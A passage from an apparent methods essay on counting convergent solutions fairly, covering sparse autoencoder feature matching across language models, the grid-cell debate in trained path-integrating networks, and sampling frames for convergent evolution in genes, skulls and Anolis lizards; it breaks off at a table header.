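All of these rules can also make two dictionaries look less alike than they are. Suppose one autoencoder represents a concept with a single direction and another spreads it equally over three perpendicular directions. The cosine between the single direction and each of the three is 1/√3, or 0.58, so none passes the 0.7 threshold, even though the three add up to exactly the original direction. If the concept were spread over two directions, each cosine would be 0.71, just above the threshold.

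Peng and colleagues found a real example of this. Their autoencoder with 4,096 features had one that responded to several senses of "transform", including mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers films. The autoencoder with 131,072 features had separate features for these senses. A one-to-one rule can pair the broad feature with at most one of the narrower ones.

Gerasimov and colleagues found something similar between seeds. The unstable features in their autoencoders lay in a region of the activation space with fewer effective dimensions than the stable ones, and the region was nearly the same in every run. A simple classifier trained to recognise unstable features in one autoencoder worked about as well on another. The autoencoders may have found the same region but divided it into different features. To check this explanation, the researchers made artificial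 data from features they had placed in a low-dimensional region. Autoencoders recovered the region but not the individual features.

This is good evidence that a failed match often reflects a different choice of directions. It doesn't show that two language models share anything, because the autoencoders in each comparison between seeds were all trained on the same model, and the region could be peculiar to that copy of GPT-2.

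Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, proposed that even if autoencoders on two models learn different features, the features may be arranged in similar ways. For example, the features for months or emotions might have similar positions relative to each other. The researchers paired each feature in one autoencoder with the feature in the other whose activity correlated best with it on the same text. They then compared the two sets using SVCCA, which finds the main directions in each set, looks for the combinations of them that correlate best, and averages those correlations. Rotating one of the sets does not change the score.

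For one pair of middle layers in Gemma-2-2B and the larger Gemma-2-9B, the score was 0.70, compared with 0.009 when the same features were paired at random. A second measure, which compares the distances between features, gave 0.195, compared with 0.0004 for random pairs. The arrangements of the paired features are clearly related, although the resemblance looks much looser on the second measure.

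Lan and colleagues computed these scores on a selected set of pairs. They dropped pairs that responded mainly to things like punctuation and spaces, pairs whose most active tokens had no word in common, and features that several others had chosen as a partner. This left roughly 10–30% of the pairs. Their reason is sound, since forcing a partner on every feature creates bad pairs that lower the score. But keeping pairs because they look alike raises the score, and shuffling the same features does not correct for that. The 0.70 describes how similarly two models arrange features that appear to have counterparts. A score for the whole dictionaries would also have to account for the 70–90% that the filters removed, and Lan and colleagues say that many features are found in only one autoencoder.

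### Disagreement between models and between tools

The studies differ in what they changed between runs, so an unmatched feature can have different explanations. If the language models differ, the feature may be missing from one of them. If only the autoencoder's seed differs, the language model is the same, so the mismatch comes from the autoencoder.

| Study | What differed | What counted as a match | Share that recurred |
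|---|---|---|---|
| Gurnee and colleagues | Language model's seed | Correlation 0.5 above the baseline | 1.3–4.2% of neurons |
| Paulo and Belrose | Autoencoder's seed | Cosine of 0.7 in encoder and decoder | 30–42% of features |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | Autoencoder's seed | Cosine of 0.7 in decoder | 75% of features |
| Peng and colleagues | Autoencoder's seed | Cosine of 0.7 in decoder | 55–92% of features |
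| Shabalin and Piotrowski | Transcoder's seed | Cosine above 0.7 in encoder and decoder | 2–30% of features |
| Peng and colleagues | Language model and autoencoder | Activity correlation of 0.7 | 8% of features |
| Lan and colleagues | Language model and autoencoder | Best activity correlation, after filtering | 10–30% of pairs |

Only the first row compares models directly, and it is also the most likely to miss features spread over several neurons. The last two rows contain both sources of disagreement. Peng and colleagues trained autoencoders with 131,072 features on two embedding models from different companies and found about 11,000 matches. Lowering the matching threshold to 0.5 raised the number to 27,000, or 21% of the dictionary.

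The two models may share more than 8% of their features, because each autoencoder finds only some of the features in its model. Suppose the models share a fraction u of their features, and an autoencoder has a chance q of finding any particular one. Two autoencoders on the same model will agree on a share q of what they find, and two on different models will agree on a share uq. Dividing the second share by the first gives u. If autoencoders of this size agreed on 40% of features when trained on the same model, an 8% overlap between models would mean that the models share about a fifth of their features. If they agreed on only 10%, the models would share about four-fifths. The seed comparisons by Peng and colleagues don't give the value of q needed here, because they stop at 32,768 features and match directions instead of activity.

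Gerasimov and colleagues showed that q is close to 1 for some features and close to 0 for others, so even with the right q, the estimate would be weighted towards the features that autoencoders find reliably. If models also tend to share those features, dividing will overstate u for the rest.

The tools used to find features can also create agreement between them. Paulo and Belrose discuss a study that matched features between neighbouring layers of the Gemma 2 models. They learned from the interpretability team at Google DeepMind that every autoencoder in the collection the study used had started from the same random seed, and they think the good matches probably depended on this. Shabalin and Piotrowski's results suggest how that could happen. In their TopK transcoders, many features that matched no neuron had barely moved from their random starting values. Whether two such transcoders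 match on these features will therefore depend on whether they started from the same seed, whatever the model contains.

Features can also match across models because the autoencoders were trained on similar text. Gerasimov and colleagues cite work showing that autoencoders trained on language models with random weights still produce features with plausible descriptions. Two autoencoders could both have a feature for percentage signs because the text used to train both was full of them. Researchers could test for this by also comparing untrained copies of the models and subtracting the share of features that match between those copies.

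Features that are stable across transcoders also aren't necessarily shared between language models. Copies of neurons were among the most stable features in the transcoders, because retraining a transcoder leaves the language model's neurons unchanged. But Gurnee and colleagues found that retraining a language model reproduces few of its neurons. If that is also true of Gemma, a feature can appear with every transcoder seed and still be specific to one trained model.

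## Grid cells in trained networks: a case where the missing runs were counted

Researchers have trained thousands of networks and counted how many solved their task without developing grid cells, a proposed universal structure. In mammals, grid cells are neurons in the medial entorhinal cortex, a brain region that helps the animal keep track of where it is. Each grid cell fires whenever the animal reaches any of a set of evenly spaced places, which form a hexagonal lattice across the floor. Cells in the same group, called a module, have the same lattice shifted by different amounts. The spacing of the lattice differs between modules.

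Grid cells seem to help with path integration, which means working out your position from your own movements. A rat can use it to find its way back in the dark. Dorrell and Whittington (2026) review two decades of theory and evidence on this link in *If Grid Cells Are the Answer, What Is the Question?*. In the most precise experiment they describe, researchers removed a receptor from the region around the hippocampus. This disrupted the grid cells but not other position-sensitive cells, and the animals became worse at path integration.

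Biologists have found grid cells in several mammals, including rats, bats and humans. These species may all have inherited them from one ancestor, so they provide little evidence on whether path integration requires a lattice. Each network trained from random starting weights is a separate trial.

### The first reports

Cueva and Wei (2018), in *Emergence of Grid-like Representations by Training Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained recurrent networks of 100 units to path integrate. At each time step, a network received the speed and direction of a simulated animal and had to output the animal's coordinates. The units' outputs fed back into the network at the next step, so it could keep a running estimate of the animal's position. Some units became active at regularly spaced places. Cueva and Wei suggested that grid cells may be "a natural solution for representing space efficiently".

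They also reported that the lattices failed to appear unless they added noise to the network and penalised it for high activity. In square arenas the lattices tended to be rectangular instead of hexagonal. They mentioned an earlier study in which Ingmar Kanitscheider and Ila Fiete had trained recurrent networks to navigate and reported no grid-like units.

Later papers made stronger claims. Andrea Banino and colleagues wrote in *Nature* in 2018 that grid-like units emerge in "a generic network trained to path integrate". *A unified theory for the origin of grid cells* (Sorscher, Mel and colleagues, 2019) used the mathematics of pattern formation to explain why. Their longer 2023 account, *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, lists among its highlights that networks trained to path integrate develop hexagonal grid cells if their units can't have negative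 activity.

Reasoning from these results to the brain is much like reasoning from a list of convergences. If networks trained only to path integrate develop the brain's code, then presumably the brain has that code because it needs to path integrate. The strength of this inference depends on how often such networks develop something else.

### More than 11,000 networks

Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, set out to estimate the probability that a network trained to path integrate will develop grid cells. They trained more than 11,000 networks on simulated walks around a box 2.2 metres square. They varied the type of recurrent network, the function that turns a unit's input into its output, the training algorithm, the random seed, the readout (the form in which the network must report its position) and several other settings.

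The simplest readout is a pair of coordinates. Another is a population of simulated place cells, modelled on neurons in the hippocampus that fire when an animal is at a particular spot. Each simulated cell has its own spot, and its activity can fall off with distance in a bell-shaped (Gaussian) curve. Its activity can also follow a narrow bell curve minus a wider one, so that it dips below its usual level in a ring around the spot. The two versions of this, the difference of Gaussians and the difference of softmaxes, scale the two curves differently.

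Schaeffer and colleagues counted a network as successful if its estimated position was on average less than 10 cm from the true one. To find grid-like units, they used a grid score, which measures whether a unit's map of activity has the symmetry of a hexagonal lattice. In a common version, one compares the map with shifted copies of itself, rotates the resulting pattern, and calculates

grid score = min(ρ₆₀, ρ₁₂₀) − max(ρ₃₀, ρ₉₀, ρ₁₅₀),

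where ρ₆₀ is the correlation between the pattern and itself rotated by 60 degrees, and so on. A perfect hexagonal lattice matches itself at 60 and 120 degrees but not at the other three angles.

Most of the networks learned to path integrate, but fewer than 10% of those had possible grid-like units. The test was lenient, because a network passed if even one of its units scored high enough. If each of 1,024 units had a one in 10,000 chance of passing by accident, about one network in ten would pass without any real grid cells. Some of the units that passed had a triangular pattern that didn't repeat.

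Schaeffer and colleagues couldn't try every combination of settings, so they concentrated on settings close to those that had produced grid cells in earlier papers. This probably made grid cells more common in their sample than they would have been in a more even search.

Whether a network developed grid-like units depended mainly on its readout.

| What the network had to output | Grid-like units |
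|---|---|
| Coordinates (x and y, or polar) | None |
| Place cells with a bell-shaped curve | None beyond what filtered noise produces |
| Place cells with a difference of Gaussians | Rare |
| Place cells with a difference of softmaxes | Present at well-chosen widths |
| The same, with several spots per cell and varied widths | None |

In one search among difference-of-Gaussians readouts, only one of 1,086 runs matched the scores that the difference of softmaxes produced. Two other runs with the same settings as that one but different seeds scored poorly.

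The shape of the readout matters because it can have a preferred spacing built in. Any curve can be written as a sum of waves, and for a difference of Gaussians the strength of the wave with frequency k is

α_E σ_E exp(−σ_E²k²/2) − α_I σ_I exp(−σ_I²k²/2),

where α_E and σ_E are the height and width of the narrow curve, and α_I and σ_I those of the wide one. A plain bell curve has only the first term, which is largest at k = 0, so no particular spacing stands out. The wide curve consists almost entirely of low frequencies. Subtracting it removes these, and with the right heights and widths the strongest remaining wave has a frequency above zero. A network that has to reproduce this readout is then pushed towards patterns that repeat at that frequency.

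The lattice spacing therefore followed the readout width that the programmer had chosen, and almost every network had only one module, whereas animals have several. Unlike the readouts that produced grid cells, real place cells often have several spots of different sizes and lack the surrounding dip. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave the simulated cells varied widths and several spots each, the networks tracked position just as well but had no grid cells.

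### Whether the other settings matter

Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2022) replied in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators* that their theory had already covered these results. Hexagonal grid cells emerged robustly where the theory predicted them, and didn't emerge where it predicted they wouldn't. On this view, the thousands of networks without grid cells don't count against the theory.

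In *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* (2023), Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues answered that the theory is about readouts, not path integration. In the theory, P is a table of the readout's value at each position, and g is the limited set of patterns that rebuilds P with the smallest error, ‖P − g gᵀP‖². This expression has no term for movement. Sorscher and colleagues had themselves shown that autoencoders, which only reproduce their input, can develop lattices when trained on these readouts without velocity information.

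Schaeffer and colleagues also argued that the theory often fails even where it should apply. Within the range where it predicts lattices, most networks with difference-of-Gaussians readouts didn't develop them. The theory also predicts that ruling out negative activity should favour hexagonal lattices over square ones, but their networks developed both.

The two groups also disagree about how sensitive the results are to the width of the readout. In a summary of the 2022 paper, its first author wrote that a width of 12 cm works well while 11 cm and 13 cm do not. Sorscher and colleagues used networks four times as large and reported robust grid cells from 11 to 13 cm. Schaeffer and colleagues then repeated their own search with networks of that larger size, testing widths from 8 to 20 cm, and again found the results highly sensitive. A third group could probably settle this by running both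 sets of code with many more seeds.

Researchers also dispute whether bell-shaped readouts can produce lattices. Sorscher and colleagues argued that they can, given the right settings, and released new code to support this. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the code used a more elaborate kind of network and produced square lattices. The square lattices disappeared when the team reduced dropout (switching off units at random during training) or changed the learning rate or the training algorithm, although the network still tracked its position well. With the original kind of network, they found no lattices at any width they tried.

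Sorscher and colleagues are right that a theory can apply only under certain conditions, and theirs isn't circular, because one can calculate which frequencies a readout contains before training any network. But if grid cells appear only with certain readouts, and appear with them even when nothing moves, the results are evidence about those readouts. They are much weaker evidence that path integration leads to grid cells, the claim that made the first reports interesting.

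### Choosing which settings to count

The two groups disagree about the results for some settings, including the bell-shaped readouts and the exact widths. Even where they accept the same results, they disagree about which runs to count in the denominator, and each choice supports a different conclusion.

| Runs counted | Share with grid-like units | What the share is evidence about |
|---|---|---|
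| All successful networks in the 2022 study | Under 10% | Whether path integration alone leads to grid cells |
| Successful networks whose readout should produce lattices, according to the theory | Disputed | Whether the theory is right about those readouts |
| Successful networks with the same constraints as the brain | Unknown | Whether the brain's circumstances make grid cells likely |

The figure in the first row depends on what share of the runs used each setting. Suppose half of the networks with a difference-of-softmaxes readout developed grid cells, and no others did. If 10% of the runs used that readout, 5% of all the networks would have grid cells. If 60% of the runs used it, 30% would. A biologist also has to choose which lineages to include, but lineages exist whether or not anyone studies them, while training settings exist only because a researcher chose to try them. The "under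 10%" is therefore not an estimate for any natural population.

The results for each separate setting don't have this problem. Adding runs with other readouts doesn't change the finding that networks that had to output coordinates had no grid-like units. A table of rates by setting is therefore more useful than a single overall share, and readers can look up the setting they care about.

The third row is the relevant one for conclusions about the brain. Dorrell and Whittington consider the need for finely tuned settings "clearly not fatal", since the brain could have those settings. This seems right, because evolution has had a long time to tune them. But we would then need a reason besides its grid cells to think the brain does have them. Dorrell and Whittington see the unrealistic shape of the simulated place cells as the more serious problem, because the lattices depend on it and many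 shapes that are more realistic don't produce them.

Comparing a network directly with the brain may not be a reliable check. One study found that trained networks could predict the activity of neurons in the mouse entorhinal cortex nearly as well as recordings from other mice could. Schaeffer and colleagues note that the same kind of network has few grid cells and only one module. They suspect that networks with more varied activity do better in such comparisons simply because the statistical model has more patterns to combine. Their evidence for this was preliminary in 2022, though groups studying vision and hearing have since found a similar relationship.

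Even a realistic network that develops grid cells doesn't show what the brain is optimising, because several objectives can lead to the same solution. One objective can also have several solutions, and the brain and a trained network might have reached different ones.

### Claims that grid cells are ubiquitous or robust

Li, Deng and Wang (2020), in *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks*, trained a network similar to that of Banino and colleagues with a high or low learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each step, and strict or loose gradient clipping, which caps the size of these moves. Of the four combinations, only a low rate with strict clipping produced hexagonal lattices. With a high learning rate, lattices with four-sided cells began to appear. When the simulated place cells covered only part of the room, the network learned its task well but showed no apparent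 lattice.

Li and colleagues found grid-like units in a wider range of networks, including a memoryless one that worked out its position from images. But a network that sorted images of handwritten digits and everyday objects produced only scattered spots, which they concede were not typical hexagonal grids. They also say that "manual fine-tuning is still necessary" to get hexagonal lattices. "Ubiquitous" is reasonable if it means that grid-like units can appear in many kinds of network, but misleading if it means that most networks have them.

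A more recent model avoids the main objection to the earlier ones, because its training targets don't include place cells. Wang, Morris and colleagues (2026), in *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields*, trained a network of 2,048 neurons to predict what an animal will sense next from its movements and a partial view of its surroundings. The network obeyed Dale's law, a rule of thumb in biology that each neuron either excites all the neurons it connects to or inhibits them all. It developed 58 grid-like units and 307 place-like units. Across ten seeds, the mean number of grid-like units was 30 (standard deviation 19).

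Wang and colleagues also removed parts of the model one at a time.

| Change to the model | Grid-like units |
|---|---|
| No change | 58 |
| Dale's law removed | 3 |
| Each neuron allowed to learn a constant offset to its activity | 0 |
| Movement signal removed | Still present |

They then varied noise, memory decay and the fraction of the view that they hid, in 1,000 combinations. Place-like units appeared in nearly all of them. Grid-like units appeared mostly at higher noise levels, and not when too much of the view was hidden. For this search the researchers lowered the required grid score from 0.3 to 0.1, which raises the number of grid-like units in the original model from 58 to 542. They ran each combination only once, with its own seed. Since the number of grid-like units varied so much between seeds, a low count for any one combination could be due to the seed, though a trend across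 many neighbouring combinations is more reliable.

On this evidence, the model's grid cells are robust to changes in the seed and to moderate changes in three settings, but not to changes in its basic design. Grid-like units also developed without the movement signal. Wang and colleagues think the network could infer its movement from the changing view.

### Whether path integration requires grid cells

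The strict version of the claim is false for Schaeffer and colleagues' task. Thousands of networks learned to track position to within 10 cm, and most of them had no grid-like units. One could object that the grid score examines one unit at a time, so it would miss a lattice spread across many units. Schaeffer and colleagues accept something like this, since they expect networks that solve the same task to share a simple underlying representation but distribute it differently over individual units.

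The task may also have been too easy to require a lattice. If each position has its own place cell, twelve cells can distinguish twelve positions. Suppose instead that the twelve cells form three modules of three, four and five, and that the cells in each module take turns firing as an animal moves along a track. The same combination of cells fires again only after 3 × 4 × 5 = 60 steps, so the twelve cells can distinguish 60 positions. A network with a thousand units in a small box has little need for this efficiency, but an animal with a large territory might. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that grid cells would emerge more reliably if networks also had to represent a very large range of positions and correct their own errors.

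Dorrell, Latham and colleagues (2022), in *Actionable Neural Representations*, approached the question mathematically. They required that each movement should change the code in the same way wherever the animal is. If g(x) is the activity of all the neurons at position x, then for every movement Δx there must be a matrix T(Δx) such that

g(x + Δx) = T(Δx) g(x) for every x.

Only codes made from a limited number of waves satisfy this. Neurons can't have negative activity, and the most efficient way to keep a sum of waves above zero is to combine waves whose frequencies form a lattice. Shifted copies of the same pattern reuse the same frequencies, which produces a module. If the frequencies are too low, the code barely changes within the animal's territory, and if they are too high, it wastes capacity on tiny distances. A hexagonal lattice fits the most frequencies into the range between these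 limits. When the code also had to separate the positions that are hardest to tell apart, the best one they found had several modules.

A claim of necessity needs this kind of argument, but the argument shows that grid cells are the best code under these constraints, and a network may solve the task with a worse one. Dorrell and Whittington conclude that networks robustly learn grid cells when they must path integrate and encode position under biological constraints, mainly low activity that is never negative. They add that exactly which constraints are necessary is still unclear. Their conclusion rests mostly on published models that did develop grid cells, and they don't report how many attempts failed. *Emergence of Grid-like Representations by Training Recurrent Networks with Conformal Normalization* (2023), by a group that builds an extra constraint into its networks, also notes that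 recurrent networks don't always learn hexagonal patterns.

Several models in the review develop hexagonal lattices without path integration, but the lattices' axes fall into two groups 30 degrees apart, a pattern biologists don't observe. Adding path integration to the same models makes the axes line up as they do in a real module. So path integration may better explain why the cells in a module are aligned than why they have lattices at all.

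Even finding grid cells in every successful network would not have shown that the networks needed them. Dorrell and Whittington cite two papers in which researchers examined trained networks with grid cells and found that other units, which respond in parallel bands across the floor, seemed to do the path integration. The networks could track their position without the grid cells. In animals, disrupting the grid cells impairs path integration, so the networks and the brain appear to do the same task in different ways.

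## Building a representative sample of evolutionary cases

Biologists can't rerun the evolution of lizards 11,000 times, the way Schaeffer and colleagues retrained their networks, but they can copy one part of that method by deciding which cases count before looking at the results. They can list every lineage that took up a particular way of life, and only then check what each one evolved. This kind of list, made before the outcomes are known, is called a sampling frame.

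### From a task to a table

Suppose a biologist wants to know whether lizards that switch to eating plants evolve short snouts, which give a stronger bite. She first defines the task without mentioning snouts, perhaps as "gets at least 90% of its food from plants". She could also define a task by an environment, such as desert, or by measured performance, such as how much of a leaf the animal digests. Any definition will be imperfect, because she can't observe the selection pressures. One lizard may live on soft fruit and another on tough leaves, and only the second has much use for a strong bite. She should repeat the analysis with cut-offs other than 90% and report all the results.

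Next, she marks every species on a lizard family tree that meets the description, including obscure ones with ordinary skulls. Many species have no recorded diet. If she infers it from the skull, which is especially tempting for fossils, species with the expected skull are more likely to get onto the list, and she can no longer use the list to test whether diet affects skulls.

Extinction can also distort the sample, just as selective reporting distorts a catalogue. Suppose twenty lineages switched to plants long ago and ten of them evolved short snouts. If six of those ten have living descendants, but only two of the other ten do, a researcher who counts only living lineages will find short snouts in six of eight, or 75%, although the true rate was 50%. If the extinct lineages died out because they were bad at eating plants, she can reasonably leave them out when asking what eating plants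 requires, but not when asking what switching to plants leads to.

She then counts separate switches to plant-eating instead of species, so thirty iguana species that inherited the diet from one ancestor count once. She uses the tree to estimate where each switch happened, but a slightly different tree may give a different count. For example, *The existence and evolution of morphotypes in Anolis lizards* repeated one analysis of 336 species on eight plausible trees, and the number of shifts to a new body type ranged from 49 to 74.

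The fourth step is to score what each lineage evolved, preferably from skulls labelled only with numbers, so that she doesn't know which animals eat plants. She needs more categories than "short snout" and "no short snout", because some lineages may have had short snouts before they switched to plants, and others may have evolved another solution, such as a longer gut. The invented figures below show what the result might look like.

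| Outcome | Separate switches | Living species |
|---|---|---|
| Snout became short after the switch | 7 | 45 |
| Snout was already short | 2 | 3 |
| Another solution | 3 | 8 |
| No adaptation found | 3 | 4 |
| Total | 15 | 60 |

Of the 13 lineages that began without a short snout, 7 evolved one, so the best estimate of how often the switch leads to a short snout is 54%. All 15 lineages live on plants, so all are solvers, and 9 of them (60%) have short snouts. Counting species instead of lineages would give 80%, because one of the short-snouted lineages happened to produce many species.

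"No adaptation found" is the hardest row to interpret. A lineage in this row may have no special adaptation, or it may have one that nobody has looked for, such as an unusual gut microbe. The biologist should still publish the row. If she dropped it as uninformative, the share of solvers with short snouts would rise from 60% to 75%, and readers couldn't tell why. With the whole table, readers can move a doubtful lineage to another row and see whether the conclusion changes.

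### A literature survey that left out famous cases

Measuring every lineage is expensive, so biologists often have to sample published studies instead. The best model for this is *The probability of genetic parallelism and convergence in natural populations* (Conte, Arnegard and colleagues, 2012), a survey that estimated how often lineages that evolve the same trait do so through the same genes. Because the survey started with lineages that had already converged, its estimates don't show how often lineages converge in the first place.

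They searched a database of journal articles for papers in evolutionary biology whose topic included "gene" and whose title contained a word beginning with "parallel" or "converg". A paper could match whether or not the lineages had used the same genes. The search returned 1,612 publications, of which 25 met their criteria. Each study had to report original data on wild populations and on a trait of the whole organism, because defining a trait by a protein usually determines the gene in advance. They also required that the repeated trait be known before its genetic basis, to exclude cases that someone investigated only because the same gene had already been found twice.

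Once a trait was in the sample, Conte and colleagues looked for every other paper on that trait in the same species. But they did not follow citations to other examples, because biologists are probably more likely to cite cases in which the same gene recurs. As a result, they included only the three cases involving the pigmentation gene *Mc1r* that their search had found (in beach mice, White Sands lizards and Mexican cavefish) and left out several other well-known ones. Ord and Summers, by contrast, added cases from experts to their survey.

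The search terms may still have slightly favoured studies that found the same gene twice. "Parallel" in a title can refer to the trait or to the genes, so those teams had an extra reason to use the word. Conte and colleagues point out that their search found several studies in which the genes differed. This shows that such studies could get into the sample, but not that they were equally likely to be included.

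### Measuring how much two lineages share

Many traits depend on several genes, so two lineages can partly share a genetic basis. Conte and colleagues measured this with

PS = Σᵢ min(pᵢ₁, pᵢ₂),

where pᵢ₁ and pᵢ₂ are the shares of the change that gene i contributed in the first and second lineage. For each gene, one takes the smaller share and then adds these up. Suppose gene X accounts for 70% of the change in one lineage and gene Y for 30%, while in the other lineage X accounts for 40% and Z for 60%. The overlap is 0.4 + 0 + 0 = 0.4. The measure is 1 if the lineages used the same genes in the same proportions, and 0 if they had none in common.

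To keep one well-studied species from dominating the sample, they averaged its populations into a single value. They then worked down the family tree, comparing each species or group with its nearest sampled relative.

They analysed two kinds of study separately. In a mapping study, researchers cross animals or plants that have the trait with others that lack it, then search the whole genome for stretches of DNA that tend to occur with the trait in the offspring. In a candidate-gene study, researchers test one or a few genes they already suspect.

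| Gene reuse | Mapping studies | Candidate-gene studies |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.32 | 0.55 |
| Populations compared with the same ancestral form | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| Lineages compared with different ancestral forms | 0.24 | 0.51 |
| Most recent common ancestors | about 0.8 | about 0.8 |
| Common ancestor about 100 million years ago | about 0.10 | about 0.40 |

The decline with age was only just statistically significant (p = 0.04, one-tailed). A decline makes sense because close relatives often share genetic variants inherited from their common ancestor, and their genes still interact in similar ways.

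The gap between the two methods could be due to chance (p = 0.10), but there are good reasons to expect candidate-gene studies to give higher estimates. They usually record only whether a gene is involved. If a gene contributes 50% of the change in one lineage and 20% in another, and the remaining genes are all different, the mapping measure is 0.2 but the candidate-gene measure is 1. Conte and colleagues also suspect that researchers are less likely to publish a failed test of a candidate gene, whereas a mapping study is worth publishing if it finds genes anywhere in the genome.

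Even moderately selective publication could explain the whole gap. An average of 0.32 corresponds to odds of 0.47, and 0.55 to odds of 1.22. So if the true average were 0.32 for both methods, publishing successful candidate-gene tests 2.6 times as often as failed ones would produce the gap. Mapping studies have errors too. Noise in the estimated contributions tends to make two lineages look less alike, while treating overlapping stretches of DNA as the same gene makes them look more alike.

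Conte and colleagues convert their averages into an "effective" number of genes. If n equally good genes were available, a second lineage would use the same one as the first with probability 1/n, so 0.32 corresponds to about three genes and 0.55 to about two. They call this calculation simplistic. An average of 0.32 could also arise if about a third of traits always reused the same gene and the others never did, and "three genes" would then describe neither group.

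### Genes that could have been used

A low effective number is more informative if we know how many genes could have produced the trait. Nine enzymes make up the pathway for a common group of flower pigments. According to Conte and colleagues, biologists had traced 37 spontaneous mutations affecting pigment intensity to five of the enzyme genes, and another 32 to genes that regulate the pathway. Yet in all seven cases where researchers had mapped a difference that evolved in nature, the change was in a regulatory gene.

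If the two kinds of mutation contributed to evolution in proportion to how often they arise, each case would have a 32 in 69 chance of involving a regulatory gene, and the chance that all seven would is about 0.5%. This assumes that the seven cases are independent and that the known mutations are representative. If so, natural selection seems to favour a small part of what mutation supplies, which the seven cases alone couldn't have shown.

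In whole-genome studies, researchers don't choose the gene in advance. Conte and colleagues describe one on threespine sticklebacks, which have repeatedly moved from the sea into fresh water. Of the DNA regions that showed signs of adaptation in one pair of marine and stream populations, 35% also separated marine from stream fish around the world. That is close to the average from mapping studies, but the two figures measure different things, because the genome researchers often didn't know which traits the regions affected.

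Sequencing more genomes has not settled how common gene reuse is. Allard and Kumar (2026) write in *The genetic foundations of convergent traits* that the frequency of genetic convergence remains uncertain at every level, from single amino acids (the units of a protein) to whole pathways. They think publication bias probably makes a shared genetic basis for convergent traits look more common than it is.

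A search for convergence can easily produce a long list. One study compared the proteins of echolocating bats and dolphins and reported signs of convergence at more than 200 places in the genome. Other researchers then applied the method to species that don't share the trait, such as cows and echolocating bats, and found similar amounts. Allard and Kumar accept that some hearing genes did converge, but the length of the original list was poor evidence of it.

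They also argue that few solutions are truly unique if one counts changes to the same pathway or gene family as matches. For example, many high-altitude bird species evolved haemoglobin that binds oxygen more tightly, mostly through different amino acid changes. Most of these cases therefore match only if one looks for changes to the same gene rather than identical changes.

Broad categories also make accidental matches more likely. Suppose thirty genes, ten in each of three pathways, could all produce a trait. Two lineages that each used one at random would share a gene 3% of the time and a pathway 33% of the time. So Allard and Kumar may be right about pathways, but a high rate of pathway matches is weaker evidence that the solution was forced.

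### Skulls sorted by diet

Surveys of published convergences miss whatever biologists didn't publish. A better approach is to choose animals by what they do and then measure how alike they are. Melstrom, Angielczyk and colleagues (2021) did this in *The limits of convergence* with the skulls of 156 living species: 89 mammals, 47 lepidosaurs (lizards and their relatives) and 20 crocodylians. They sorted the species into carnivores, insectivores, omnivores and herbivores, with a cut-off for the specialists of about 90% of the diet, which they acknowledge is arbitrary.

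They photographed each skull from above and from the side, marked corresponding points on it, and compared the shapes after removing differences in size and position. If diet led to a particular skull shape, a plant-eating lizard's skull should resemble a plant-eating mammal's. Instead, the three groups mostly had their own shapes.

| Share of the variation in skull shape explained by | Seen from above | Seen from the side |
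|---|---|---|
| Which of the three groups a species belongs to | 46% | 39% |
| Diet, ignoring relatedness | 7% | 4% |
| Diet, allowing for relatedness | 3% | 4% |

After allowing for relatedness, diet had a statistically significant effect on skull shape only in side view. Animals with the same diet often had very different skulls. Horses, kangaroos, deer and cottontail rabbits evolved long faces independently, and a compiler could list them as four origins of the long-faced plant-eater. But giant pandas, red pandas and wombats also eat plants and have short faces, probably because they need a strong bite for tough food. Among the carnivores, many seals have short snouts and crocodiles have long ones. Monitor lizards also have long snouts but unusually weak bites, which suggests that they hunt differently.

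Species can respond to a diet in the same way and still look different. If eating plants shortened every animal's snout by a tenth, a plant-eating crocodile's snout would still be much longer than a lizard's. The analysis that allows for relatedness should detect a consistent change like this, but it attributed only 3–4% of the variation to diet. This may be partly because the categories are so broad. "Herbivore" includes animals that eat seaweed, grass, fruit and eucalyptus leaves, which don't all require the same skull.

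The sample wasn't random either. Melstrom and colleagues preferred species that earlier studies had included, groups with varied diets and, in some cases, animals with extreme skulls. They left out birds, turtles, snakes, primates and whales, mainly because these lack teeth or the points needed for the comparison. Leaving out whales removed a well-known candidate for convergence, since an earlier study had found that river dolphins and gharials (long-snouted crocodylians) have similar skulls and eat similar prey. Melstrom and colleagues reply that no marine mammal has the enlarged bones that crocodylians have at the back of the palate. That is probably true, but their finding applies to the toothed animals they could measure and the skull features all those animals share.

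### Every anole on four islands

Anolis lizards have long been a favourite example of convergence, so there is good reason to worry about how biologists chose the evidence. In *Testing for exceptional among-island convergence in Greater Antillean Anolis*, Mahler, Ingram and colleagues warn that large groups of species will produce many lookalikes by chance, so striking pairs from different islands may be coincidental. To address this, Mahler measured 100 of the 119 species on Cuba, Hispaniola, Jamaica and Puerto Rico, according to National Geographic.

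Mahler, Ingram and colleagues applied two tests in *Exceptional Convergence on the Macroevolutionary Landscape in Island Lizard Radiations* (2013). The first finds each species' closest match on another island and compares the average difference between matched species with the average in simulations of chance evolution. The second uses Ingram and Mahler's method to count how often separate lineages evolved towards the same ideal measurements. Losos, one of the researchers, reports in *Replaying The Tape Of Life* (Anole Annals, 2013) that both tests found far more convergence than expected by chance.

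The match between islands isn't complete. Biologists recognise six main types of anole, and Losos notes that the type that lives on grass and bushes is missing from Jamaica, while the one that lives on tree trunks is missing from Jamaica and Puerto Rico. So the six types fill 21 of the 24 possible places on the four islands, or 88%. But biologists recognised these types because they recur. Losos also lists lizards with no counterpart elsewhere, such as a Hispaniolan species that lives in leaf litter and a Cuban group that looks like chameleons and eats snails. Adding these two types lowers the figure to 23 of 32, or 72%, and he says there are others.

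All three gaps are on the two smaller islands, and Mahler and colleagues conclude that the available area affects whether lineages evolve new ways of living. Habitat also matters. *Evolutionary opportunity and the limits of community similarity in replicate radiations*, a survey of anoles at different elevations, found that communities on Jamaica and Hispaniola had similar numbers of species and average body forms in the lowlands but diverged in the highlands. Predicting the anoles of another island would therefore require knowing its size and terrain.

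Whether a type counts as convergent also depends on the measure. *A new, fast method to search for morphological convergence with shape data* tested the six types with a new measure based on the angle between species' body shapes, adjusted for the time since they separated. It also lists results from two older measures by Stayton. One measures how much of the difference between lineages later disappeared, and the other counts the lineages that entered the same region of possible shapes.

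| Type, by where it lives | Angle between shapes | Difference closed | Lineages entering the region |
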